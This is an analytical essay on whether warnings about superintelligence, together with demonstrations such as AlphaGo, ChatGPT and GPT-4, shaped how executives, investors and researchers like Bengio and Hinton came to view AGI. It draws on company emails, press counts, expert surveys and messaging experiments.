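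Within about a week of ChatGPT's launch, this newsletter from a large newspaper was bringing warnings about AI risk to people who had never looked for them. Anyone who first heard of AI risk there learned about the warnings and ChatGPT together, which makes it harder to measure how earlier reading affected people's interpretation of ChatGPT.

### Google's "code red"

Google's management declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT, according to Grant and Metz of the New York Times, which obtained a memo and an audio recording. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, upended many groups' work, and managers reassigned teams from research and from trust and safety to develop new AI products. One executive called the effort make or break for Google's future.

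Google saw ChatGPT as a commercial threat. Digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of its revenue the previous year, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Chatbots also mix fiction with fact, which could damage Google's brand. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, and its researchers had developed the technology behind ChatGPT. According to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*, Pichai brought the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin into several meetings on the problem.

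This strongly supports the view that the demonstrations were enough. Google had owned DeepMind for almost nine years, so the AGI reading was well represented inside the company, yet Google had not offered the public anything like ChatGPT. It hurried when it saw a threat to its main business. The executives may also have feared losing a race to AGI, and whoever leaked the memo may have found the search story more interesting. Page, who by Musk's account expected AI to bring utopia, could well have seen it as a race to AGI. But a company concerned only with search advertising would have done much the same.

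### Microsoft's three investments

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI are better documented, because two court cases made its executives' emails public. Sherwood News reports that from 2016 Microsoft charged OpenAI $10 million for $60 million worth of computing, for a project to beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. In August 2017 Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for much more computing, probably worth about $300 million at list prices. He promised "major new breakthroughs", but the emails show that Microsoft's executives were unimpressed at first.

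In June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates about why he had begun to take the leading AI laboratories more seriously. The exchange later became public as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott admitted that he had been highly dismissive while the laboratories competed over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used the infrastructure they had built to make language models. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT, a Google language model, even though it had the template. Meanwhile, Google was putting such models into its products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had risen by ten percentage points, and Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good".

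Scott's account supports the premise that the demonstrations were ambiguous, since he was a well-informed executive and had dismissed the game demonstrations as stunts. It also counts against the idea that the warnings made Microsoft invest, because what made him "very, very worried" was being years behind a competitor. Nadella forwarded the email that evening to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained why he wanted to invest.

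The email also shows how other people's belief in AGI could have made Scott want what they had built, even if he did not share that belief. He was interested in OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, because of "the scale of their ambition", which he thought was driving the design of everything from data centres to chips. At OpenAI and DeepMind that ambition was AGI.

Much of the email is still redacted. It was released in the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. Lawyers in that case cared about competition with Google, and the redactions could easily cover a paragraph about AGI.

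Six weeks later the two companies announced a $1 billion investment and repeatedly talked about AGI. Microsoft (2019) said in its press release that OpenAI would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". Altman called AGI the most important technological development in human history. Nadella's statement called AI one of the most transformative technologies of our time but did not mention AGI. In a newsletter for business readers, *Microsoft Invests In Artificial General Intelligence* (Dunn and Murray, 2019) presented the investment as a sign that Microsoft was focused on the far future.

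OpenAI (2019) was unusually explicit in presenting AI results as steps toward AGI in its own announcement. Brockman listed an advance for every year since 2012, including image recognition, simple video games, complex board games and writing text, and attributed them all to neural networks with increasing computing power. He thus presented a board-game program and a text generator as successive results of one approach. He admitted that each task still took a lot of manual engineering. He defined AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, which is much more demanding than doing most economically valuable work.

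When Microsoft (2023) announced its third investment in OpenAI, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, the companies no longer described their partnership in terms of AGI. Microsoft called the deal a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" and compared AI's likely effect with that of the personal computer, the internet, mobile devices and the cloud. Altman spoke of "advanced AI" instead of AGI, and OpenAI (2023) used the same words when it linked the deal to its mission.

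Microsoft and OpenAI talked less about AGI in 2023 than in 2019, the opposite of what one might expect if ChatGPT had persuaded Microsoft that AGI was coming. The most likely reason is that OpenAI had little to sell in 2019, so the companies had to describe the investment by its distant goal. By 2023 they could point to a product that more than a million people had tried in its first week. Microsoft may also have had a legal motive. OpenAI had offered in 2019 to license "pre-AGI technologies". Under the arrangements at the time, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached, so Microsoft had little to gain from suggesting that it might be near.

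### Gates and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*

In March 2023, people close to Microsoft who had seen GPT-4 early published two interpretations of it within a day of each other. GPT-4 was the successor to the model behind ChatGPT. In his essay *The Age of AI Has Begun*, published on 21 March, Bill Gates wrote that he had seen two revolutionary demonstrations in his life. The first was of the graphical user interface in 1980, and the second was in September 2022, when OpenAI showed him a model that could pass an advanced school biology exam. He had expected that challenge to keep the company busy for two or three years.

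Gates wrote that AGI did not exist yet and that none of the breakthroughs of the previous months had brought it substantially closer. He expected AI to matter as much as the microprocessor or the internet, and spent most of the essay on health, education and office work. At the end he named three books that had shaped his thinking, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The essay fits poorly with the combined account. Gates had read the warning and said publicly in 2015 that superintelligence worried him. He then saw a very impressive early demonstration but did not conclude that AGI was near. One person can't refute a claim about what readers did on average, and a founder of Microsoft may naturally see a new platform for software. But his case shows that someone could know the argument and admire the demonstration without taking the demonstration as confirmation of the argument.

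On 22 March, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, still incomplete version of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, who described a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. They defined AGI as a system with these abilities at or above the human level.

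The Microsoft researchers rejected a definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. They objected that it leaves out systems that answer hard questions without having any goals of their own. The machine Bostrom fears is dangerous largely because it pursues goals, so the researchers could count a system as early AGI even if it was not the kind he warned about.

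Their method was closer to a psychologist's interview than to a standard test. The researchers did not know the full details of GPT-4's training data, which might have included the usual benchmarks, so they made up tasks that were unlikely to be in it. They asked GPT-4 to write a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. They also had it draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in documents. To check that it hadn't just memorised a drawing, they removed the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back.

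The researchers also reported that GPT-4 made simple arithmetic mistakes. It did badly when an answer required planning ahead, because it wrote one word after another and couldn't go back. It also did not keep learning from experience after training. GPT-4 was therefore weak in or lacked several of the abilities on the psychologists' list.

Marcus objected that outsiders couldn't check the claims because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's design or training data. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that the paper was an example of big companies using the research paper format for publicity. Microsoft had also tested a different version from the one OpenAI released, so other researchers could not repeat the experiments exactly. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

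"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" never specified what result would have counted against its claim. A good drawing of a unicorn was taken as support, while a wrong sum was treated as a limitation for later models to fix. But the paper had better evidence of generality than anyone had after AlphaGo. One model wrote code, proofs and verse without separate training for each, and that breadth is a large part of what people mean by AGI. The paper's argument doesn't depend on the warnings about superintelligence, since it starts from psychologists' ideas about intelligence and then tries the model on different tasks.

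Other researchers were also struck by ChatGPT or GPT-4. In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI on detecting AI-written text, compared GPT's arrival to the birth of a first child or the solution of a field's central problem. He expressed wonder at an old dream coming true, but did not quite forecast AGI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected figures in AI, revised their views of its danger that year.

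### Why GPT-3 caused less of a stir

ChatGPT ran on an upgraded version of GPT-3, which had a much quieter reception in 2020, though Roose remembers a flurry of excitement and Altman tweeted that July that the hype was "way too much". In Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*, Altman recalls that people couldn't build many great businesses on GPT-3 but loved to talk to it, although it was terrible at chat. A few people saw GPT-3 as a step toward AGI at the time. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who had followed the writing on superintelligence for years, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that GPT-3 was a sign that making such models larger might lead to AGI. As the combined account predicts, someone who knew the arguments responded to a demonstration that most people ignored. The public's reaction in 2022 was due in large part to a free website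 and a conversational format, neither of which brought AGI closer.

### What the AGI reading adds to a commercial one

It is hard to show that the AGI reading mattered after ChatGPT, because a product with millions of users can attract capital from people who never think about AGI. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire.

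As a simple bet that ignores the years of waiting, Microsoft's investment of $13 billion for a chance at $92 billion was worth making if the chance was better than about 14%. An investor could reach 14% by thinking about office software, search and cloud computing, so even the size of the investment can be explained without AGI. But the $92 billion target may understate what Microsoft expected, because OpenAI's profit cap limited what investors could earn. An investor who expected AGI to be worth trillions might still have set a much smaller target.

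Executives spoke to shareholders in commercial terms too. When Microsoft reported its quarterly results the day after the 2023 deal, Nadella said the next major wave of computing was being born. On Alphabet's earnings call in early February, Pichai said people would soon be able to use Google's language models as a companion to search. Executives tell shareholders what they think they value, so these statements are better evidence of what the market wanted than of what either man believed.

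The AGI reading seems to explain more about the direction of the earlier bets. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus. An ordinary software investor would have asked for the product, but Microsoft paid for a computing platform of unprecedented scale to train general models for an organisation that planned not to become a product company. Scott's email, however, suggests a commercial reason for the same choice. Google was using one kind of language model to improve both search and email, and a company that had never heard of AGI might also have wanted general models because one of them can serve many products.

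A company that thought AGI was close and would be worth more than everything else would have fought hard for the rights to it. Microsoft accepted a licence that excluded AGI, which suggests either that it thought AGI was distant or that OpenAI would not have agreed to anything else. OpenAI cared enough about AGI to keep it out of the deal. Its belief in AGI therefore influenced the terms of the partnership, as Hassabis's had when he sold DeepMind, while Microsoft may have been thinking about Google.

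The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* describes an internal email from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and People Matters quotes Nadella as writing that he did not want Microsoft to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the stronger company. Nadella also testified that Google had been Microsoft's main AI competitor since it bought DeepMind. If so, belief in AGI affected Microsoft indirectly. Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind because they believed in AGI, and Google's purchase of the company gave Microsoft a rival to worry about.

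According to GeekWire, Scott learned of OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018 and wondered whether its big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to concentrate machine-learning talent so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk, the largest of those donors, told the jury in 2026 that the $10 billion investment convinced him that OpenAI was straying from its nonprofit mission. He also asked whether anyone really wanted Microsoft "controlling digital superintelligence". The donors had paid for an organisation that commercial investors could later expand, and at least one of them, Musk, feared superintelligence. Microsoft might have built language models without OpenAI, but in 2019 Scott thought the company was years behind.

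## What press counts, forecasts and message experiments measure

Emails and interviews show how a few founders and executives interpreted AlphaGo and ChatGPT. The uptake premise, that people who had encountered the warnings more often saw AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI, is about observers in general. Press counts, surveys and experiments cover far more people, but most measure something slightly different, such as how often newspapers mention danger or how likely people think extinction is.

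### Newspaper coverage before and after AlphaGo

In the longest press count, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles from one newspaper, the New York Times, published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to label each one for its attitude to AI and for particular hopes and fears. The share of articles discussing AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and began to rise sharply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

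The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. The data end about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so most of that increase came before the match. Earlier demonstrations, such as IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, may have contributed. Films may have too, because the label explicitly covered scenarios like those in *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*, and a journalist could write a paragraph that fit it without having heard of Bostrom.

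The increase is also based on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if at least one of the three labellers saw it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong.

Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know why coverage took off in 2009. They note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where AI scientists had discussed the field's long-term future. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. Because better technology and public discussion of its dangers arrived at nearly the same time, the count can't show which of them editors were responding to.

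Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, studied five newspapers' AI coverage from January 2009 to September 2018 and closely read a sample of 399 articles. They sampled in proportion to each year's total, so the sample also shows how fast coverage grew. Their percentages imply about 10 articles from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 123 from 2017. Coverage nearly tripled in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match, but it had already more than doubled the year before. With numbers this small and growth already steep, it is hard to isolate any effect of the match. The size of the full set is also uncertain, because they report a total of 2,485 articles but their figures for the five papers add up to 2,211.

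Business and the economy was the main topic of 143 of the 399 articles, while AI as a threat was the main topic of 34. Coverage of AI as a threat peaked in 2018, and the share of articles touching on ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018. Chuan and colleagues found that newspapers wrote about threats to human existence in vaguer terms than about job losses or privacy.

Newspaper talk of danger therefore rose both before and after AlphaGo. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes a simpler sequence for the later period, in which ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and the faster development then increased concern about extinction. That may well be right about the years after 2022, which neither count covers. It fits the Times in the early 2010s less well, because fear of losing control was already growing then and no AI product had an audience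 close to ChatGPT's.

Neither count measured whether an article treated a particular result as progress toward AGI. The counts suggest that newspaper readers had some chance of seeing the warnings before AlphaGo, but they are weaker evidence that readers adopted them.

### What surveys of experts can show

Surveys address the question more directly because respondents say what they believe. The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how respondents to these surveys saw progress toward human-level AI. This seems to favour the view that the demonstrations were enough on their own.

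Two surveys can't show how much of a change in opinion came from a demonstration and how much from warnings about superintelligence. Suppose 10% of researchers saw AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI before ChatGPT and 30% did afterwards. ChatGPT alone might account for all 20 points, or ChatGPT and the warnings might each account for five, with the other ten appearing only among people who had encountered both. The survey results would be the same in either case. Many new warnings also appeared in the same months, including the May 2023 statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

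Comparing researchers who had read the warnings earlier with researchers who hadn't would help show whether the warnings changed how researchers interpreted AI demonstrations. But those who read the warnings chose to, and they may already have been inclined to see the demonstrations as steps toward AGI.

Forecasts also depend on how a survey defines AGI, as Field notes. Two surveys that use different definitions can differ by decades without anyone having changed their mind, so only repeated use of the same question can show whether forecasts moved around the time of a demonstration. The surveys also ask about extinction in several ways. For one version, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher answers than the rest.

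Field's survey of 111 AI experts is one of the few to include questions close to the issue of whether AI demonstrations are steps toward AGI. He defined AGI strictly, as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce it, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers' average agreement that existing methods could be enough was 3.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

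The uptake premise predicts this pattern, since safety researchers know the warnings best, but the evidence is weak. Field's percentages imply that only about eight safety researchers took part, and most of them came from a single AI safety fellowship. People usually join such a fellowship because they already think advanced AI is coming. Across the whole sample, those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation) were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

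### Experiments that vary the message

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. To keep people from choosing what they read, the experiments randomly assigned them to see five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, headlines about present harms such as bias, headlines about benefits, or no headlines. The warnings raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

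Five headlines had a real effect of a quarter of a point, and a book might have a much larger one. But the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so a higher answer could mean that AI seemed more capable or only more dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions. All the participants answered more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they had probably already seen or heard about a striking demonstration. The experiments therefore measure how warnings affect such people, with no comparison group of people who hadn't encountered one.

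Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to separating danger from ability. Their main experiment found that describing AI in human terms mostly didn't change opinions. They also surveyed 97 people before and after giving them a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, the readers had a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

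The packet does not seem to have made AI look more capable. One group of questions asked whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years and whether it would replace experts. On the combined score, the data were about seven times more likely if the packet had no effect than if it had one. Seeing AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI depends more on believing that AI could do a doctor's job than on believing that it could cause a disaster. The result is only suggestive, because Hou and colleagues had no comparison group for this packet and the combined score mixes what people expect with what they would prefer. But it counts against the idea that frightening articles automatically make AI seem powerful.

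Talks may be more persuasive than packets, at least for people new to the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event on a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similarly bad rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose by six points. Among people who had heard little about the subject, estimates rose by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

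Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, which had no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience was unusual too, since its median before the talk was ten times that of the AI researchers, though part of that gap may come from an added clause asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible, because people who have already heard an argument have less to learn from hearing it again.

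Field's experiment tested a similar idea on experts. He randomly assigned each of them to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The warnings produced no significant change in beliefs, including beliefs about how near or feasible AGI is. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. A comparison between two groups of that size will usually miss any difference smaller than about one point on a five-point scale, although also asking people about their beliefs beforehand helps somewhat. The experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

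*From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis (Obozintsev, 2018), comes closest to testing the combined account because it varied two frames at once. Obozintsev edited a New York Times article about software that recognises emotions into four versions. One stressed social progress, one stressed a "Pandora's box" of dangers, one did both and one did neither. Among the 176 students, those who read both frames felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than the frames' separate effects would predict (p = 0.03). Nothing else she measured changed, including the belief that machines will someday replicate human thinking.

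That single result may be a coincidence. Obozintsev tested for three possible effects on each of twelve outcomes, and about two of those 36 tests should look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The "Pandora's box" version was also about privacy and intrusive employers, and did not mention superintelligence. When she asked students what AI made them think of, many wrote about robots taking over, whichever version they had read, so they seem to have got that idea elsewhere.

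Another experiment, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see whether warnings lead people to act. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children mobilised them most. The test was about political engagement, and none of these experiments gave participants the chance to invest in an AI company.

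### A two-by-two experiment

None of the experiments above varied both the warnings and the demonstration. A test of the combined account would randomly decide whether each person reads a risk argument or an unrelated article about AI, and separately whether they then see a demonstration or an ordinary product video. That produces four groups. Afterwards, everyone says how far they think AI has progressed toward AGI, and the researchers count how many take the AGI reading. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

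| | Ordinary video | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated article | 25% | 30% |
| Risk argument | 30% | 40% |

The risk argument alone adds five points and the demonstration alone adds five. If the effects simply added up, the group that got both would be at 35%. It is at 40%, so the joint effect is five points:

joint effect = 40% − 30% − 30% + 25% = 5 points

Detecting an effect of that size takes a very large sample, because the estimate combines the random error of four groups. If about 30% of each group takes the AGI reading, the variance of each group's share is 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ n, or 0.21 ÷ n, where n is the number of people in the group. The four variances add up to 0.84 ÷ n, and the standard error is the square root of that.

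To have an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). So:

n = 2.8² × 0.84 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 2,630

The experiment needs about 2,600 people per group, or roughly 10,500 in total, almost as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited in all three of their experiments. With Obozintsev's 44 students per group, a researcher could reliably detect a joint effect only if it were about 39 points or larger. Failing to find a joint effect in a small study is therefore almost no evidence against the combined account.

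The demonstration would have to be new to the participants. Nearly everyone has now seen a chatbot, so an experiment that used one would have no comparison group that hadn't already seen one. Researchers could use an unfamiliar result that doesn't depend on a famous product, but it would have to be impressive enough for some people to read it as progress toward AGI and ambiguous enough for others not to.

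If a warning about superintelligence changes how people read a demonstration, the cause may be its premise that AGI is coming rather than the danger it describes. A third article, as confident as the warning that AGI is coming but hopeful about the effects, would separate the two explanations. It would add two groups and more than 5,000 people to the experiment.

### Why the public can't stand in for investors and founders

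Even a perfect experiment on the public might miss the effect that mattered historically, because an average hides rare, extreme reactions like those of the few people who founded DeepMind and OpenAI. If the writing and the demonstration together led one person in a thousand to start an AI company, a group of 2,600 would contain two or three such people, and their answers would barely change the group's average.

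Investors and founders also differ from the public in how they encountered the arguments. Legg spent years on a doctorate about machine superintelligence, while a participant in an online experiment reads headlines for a few minutes. Investors also have to weigh the price, as Thiel did with DeepMind. Institutions can respond to a warning in ways that no single reader does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result about individuals leaves open how such narratives affect funding and regulators' attention.

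Researchers could recruit investors and ask them to allocate real money. There are far fewer of them, so the experiment could detect only large effects. By the same formula, about 165 people per group, or 660 in all, would be enough to detect a joint effect of 20 points. But professional investors in 2026 have already seen years of demonstrations and heard most of the warnings. If the two causes partly duplicate each other once people take AGI seriously, as in the earlier example with invented odds, these investors might show no joint effect even if investors in 2010 would have shown a large one.

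## How demonstrations made the warnings believable, and who supplied the frame

In the combined account, the warnings came first and changed what people saw in AlphaGo or ChatGPT. Demonstrations can also change how people judge the warnings. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who did as much as anyone to develop neural networks, had both known the risk arguments for years before 2023 without giving them much weight. Both say language models changed their minds.

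### What Bengio and Hinton changed their minds about

Bengio described the change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had evaluated a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of superhuman AI. He says he understood its argument intellectually but still believed that AI research was on a good path. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that society would get many benefits from weaker systems long before then.

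He first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and found enough incoherent answers to conclude that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and then GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better. He thought OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power and more or better training, without fundamentally changing the design. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

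TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", which is more dramatic than his own account. In both accounts, he adjusted over the winter and spring. During that time he signed the open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments and began to read more about AI safety. He came away convinced that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio encountered a warning, then a demonstration, then more warnings. His reasons for expecting AGI sooner were technical, and he could have had them without reading Russell. Russell's book may have helped him see why an early arrival would be dangerous. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio writes that he had been interested in the topic "for about a decade", though his examples of earlier concerns are discrimination and concentrated power rather than loss of control.

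In 2015, before the demonstrations, Hinton told Bostrom at the Royal Society not to expect AI before 2070, according to The New Yorker. When the magazine's reporter asked him whether people could control an AI, he said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence", and named a baby and its mother as the exception. In May 2023 he made almost the same argument, with the same exception, to Lazarus in *The godfather of AI* (2023). But he now thought machines might become smarter than people in twenty years, or perhaps five.

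Hinton told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", which is accurate if he meant that he knew the argument and put it aside. He also remembered his old forecast accurately. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as having thought that such AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and the date in his 2015 forecast, 2070, was then 55 years away.

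Hinton credits PaLM, not ChatGPT, with changing his mind. He was shocked that PaLM, a language model at Google, where he worked, could explain why a joke was funny. He said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the programs imitating them. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he was now struck that models with far fewer connections than a brain hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Copies of a model can also share whatever one of them learns, much faster than people can teach each other. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether such systems would become more intelligent than people.

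A made-up calculation shows how a demonstration can make an old argument persuasive without adding anything to it. Suppose someone thinks that superhuman AI, whenever it arrives, has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years, the risk over that period is 1%. If a chatbot convinces him that the chance of arrival is 90%, the risk becomes 9%, though his view of whether AI can be controlled hasn't changed. Someone who had never considered loss of control, and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, would go from 0.01% to 0.09% and probably not notice. As with investment, the writing and the demonstration multiply each other's effect, but here the effect is to alarm scientists.

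Bengio and Hinton are only two people, and their views on the danger drew attention partly because they had changed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same chatbots and went on dismissing the danger. Bengio and Hinton also changed their minds after Microsoft's $10 billion had gone to OpenAI, so their change can't explain the early investment. It may have mattered more for what came next, because people who had never heard of Bostrom could now hear the warning from the scientists who had built the technology.

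### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no demonstration would bring general agreement that AGI was close. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people worry more about looking foolish than about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it.

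Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would serve as a general alarm. This was partly because he thought the first impressive tasks machines mastered would tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Like Bostrom, he used chess as his example, citing Deep Blue. AlphaGo seemed different to him because DeepMind had used fairly general techniques. But he accepted that anyone could argue that Go had also turned out to be easier than expected, and that he could not prove them wrong.

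He also doubted that experts' confident forecasts came from any model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything.

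The claim about agreement has largely held up. A commentary in *Nature* declared in early 2026 that language models already are AGI, and Salvaggio (2026) disputed it within weeks in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. In a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When Hinton told the television programme *60 Minutes* that neural networks had finally worked well, Marcus called even "work well" tendentious in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, though he granted that generative AI worked better than most people had expected.

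The essay was less accurate about how the field's leaders would behave. Yudkowsky imagined the heads of major research groups still scolding people for worrying about the destruction of life on Earth when AGI was almost complete. But the heads of the leading AI companies signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. He had offered the scenario as an illustration and described it as implausibly specific, so it would be harsh to call it a failed prediction. He had also allowed that more eminent scientists might come to share his concern, as Russell had.

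Yudkowsky's list of what would convince the sceptics is harder to reconcile with his argument. One item was an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", which he equated with AGI having arrived. A commenter later asked under the essay whether ChatGPT, which did seem smart in conversation, was therefore already AGI. Most researchers would say no. If they are right, a sign came before AGI and moved at least some eminent doubters, which is more than readers of the essay had reason to expect.

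Hinton's resignation may have come closer to an alarm than any chatbot did, since it showed other scientists that a respected colleague was no longer embarrassed to worry. He told a conference that week, "I'm sounding the alarm". But Brown reports that more than 27,000 people had already shown their concern by signing the letter calling for a pause.

Continued disagreement about the signs of AGI doesn't show that AGI is near. As Yudkowsky says, people would also disagree about them if AGI were a century away.

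### Whether warnings work as advertising

Bengio and Hinton adopted a frame that other people had written. Critics of the AI industry argue that the companies gain when that frame spreads. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses "criti-hype" to mean criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers and then worries about them. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which interviews him, says that people predict ruin "when they're selling something".

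The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that claims of imminent AGI are central to the companies' pitch to investors. It thinks warnings have a "Streisand effect", drawing attention and customers to the thing they oppose. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) treats the hopeful and fearful versions as one belief, which it rejects, that a machine will either bring limitless abundance or wipe people out.

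The argument needs four premises:

1. A warning makes the product look more powerful.
2. Looking powerful brings the company money or political favour.
3. This gain is larger than whatever the warning costs the company.
4. Companies give or encourage warnings for this reason.

The first three are enough to say that warnings work as advertising. The fourth adds a motive.

The studies by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues give mixed evidence on the first premise, and neither involved investors or officials.

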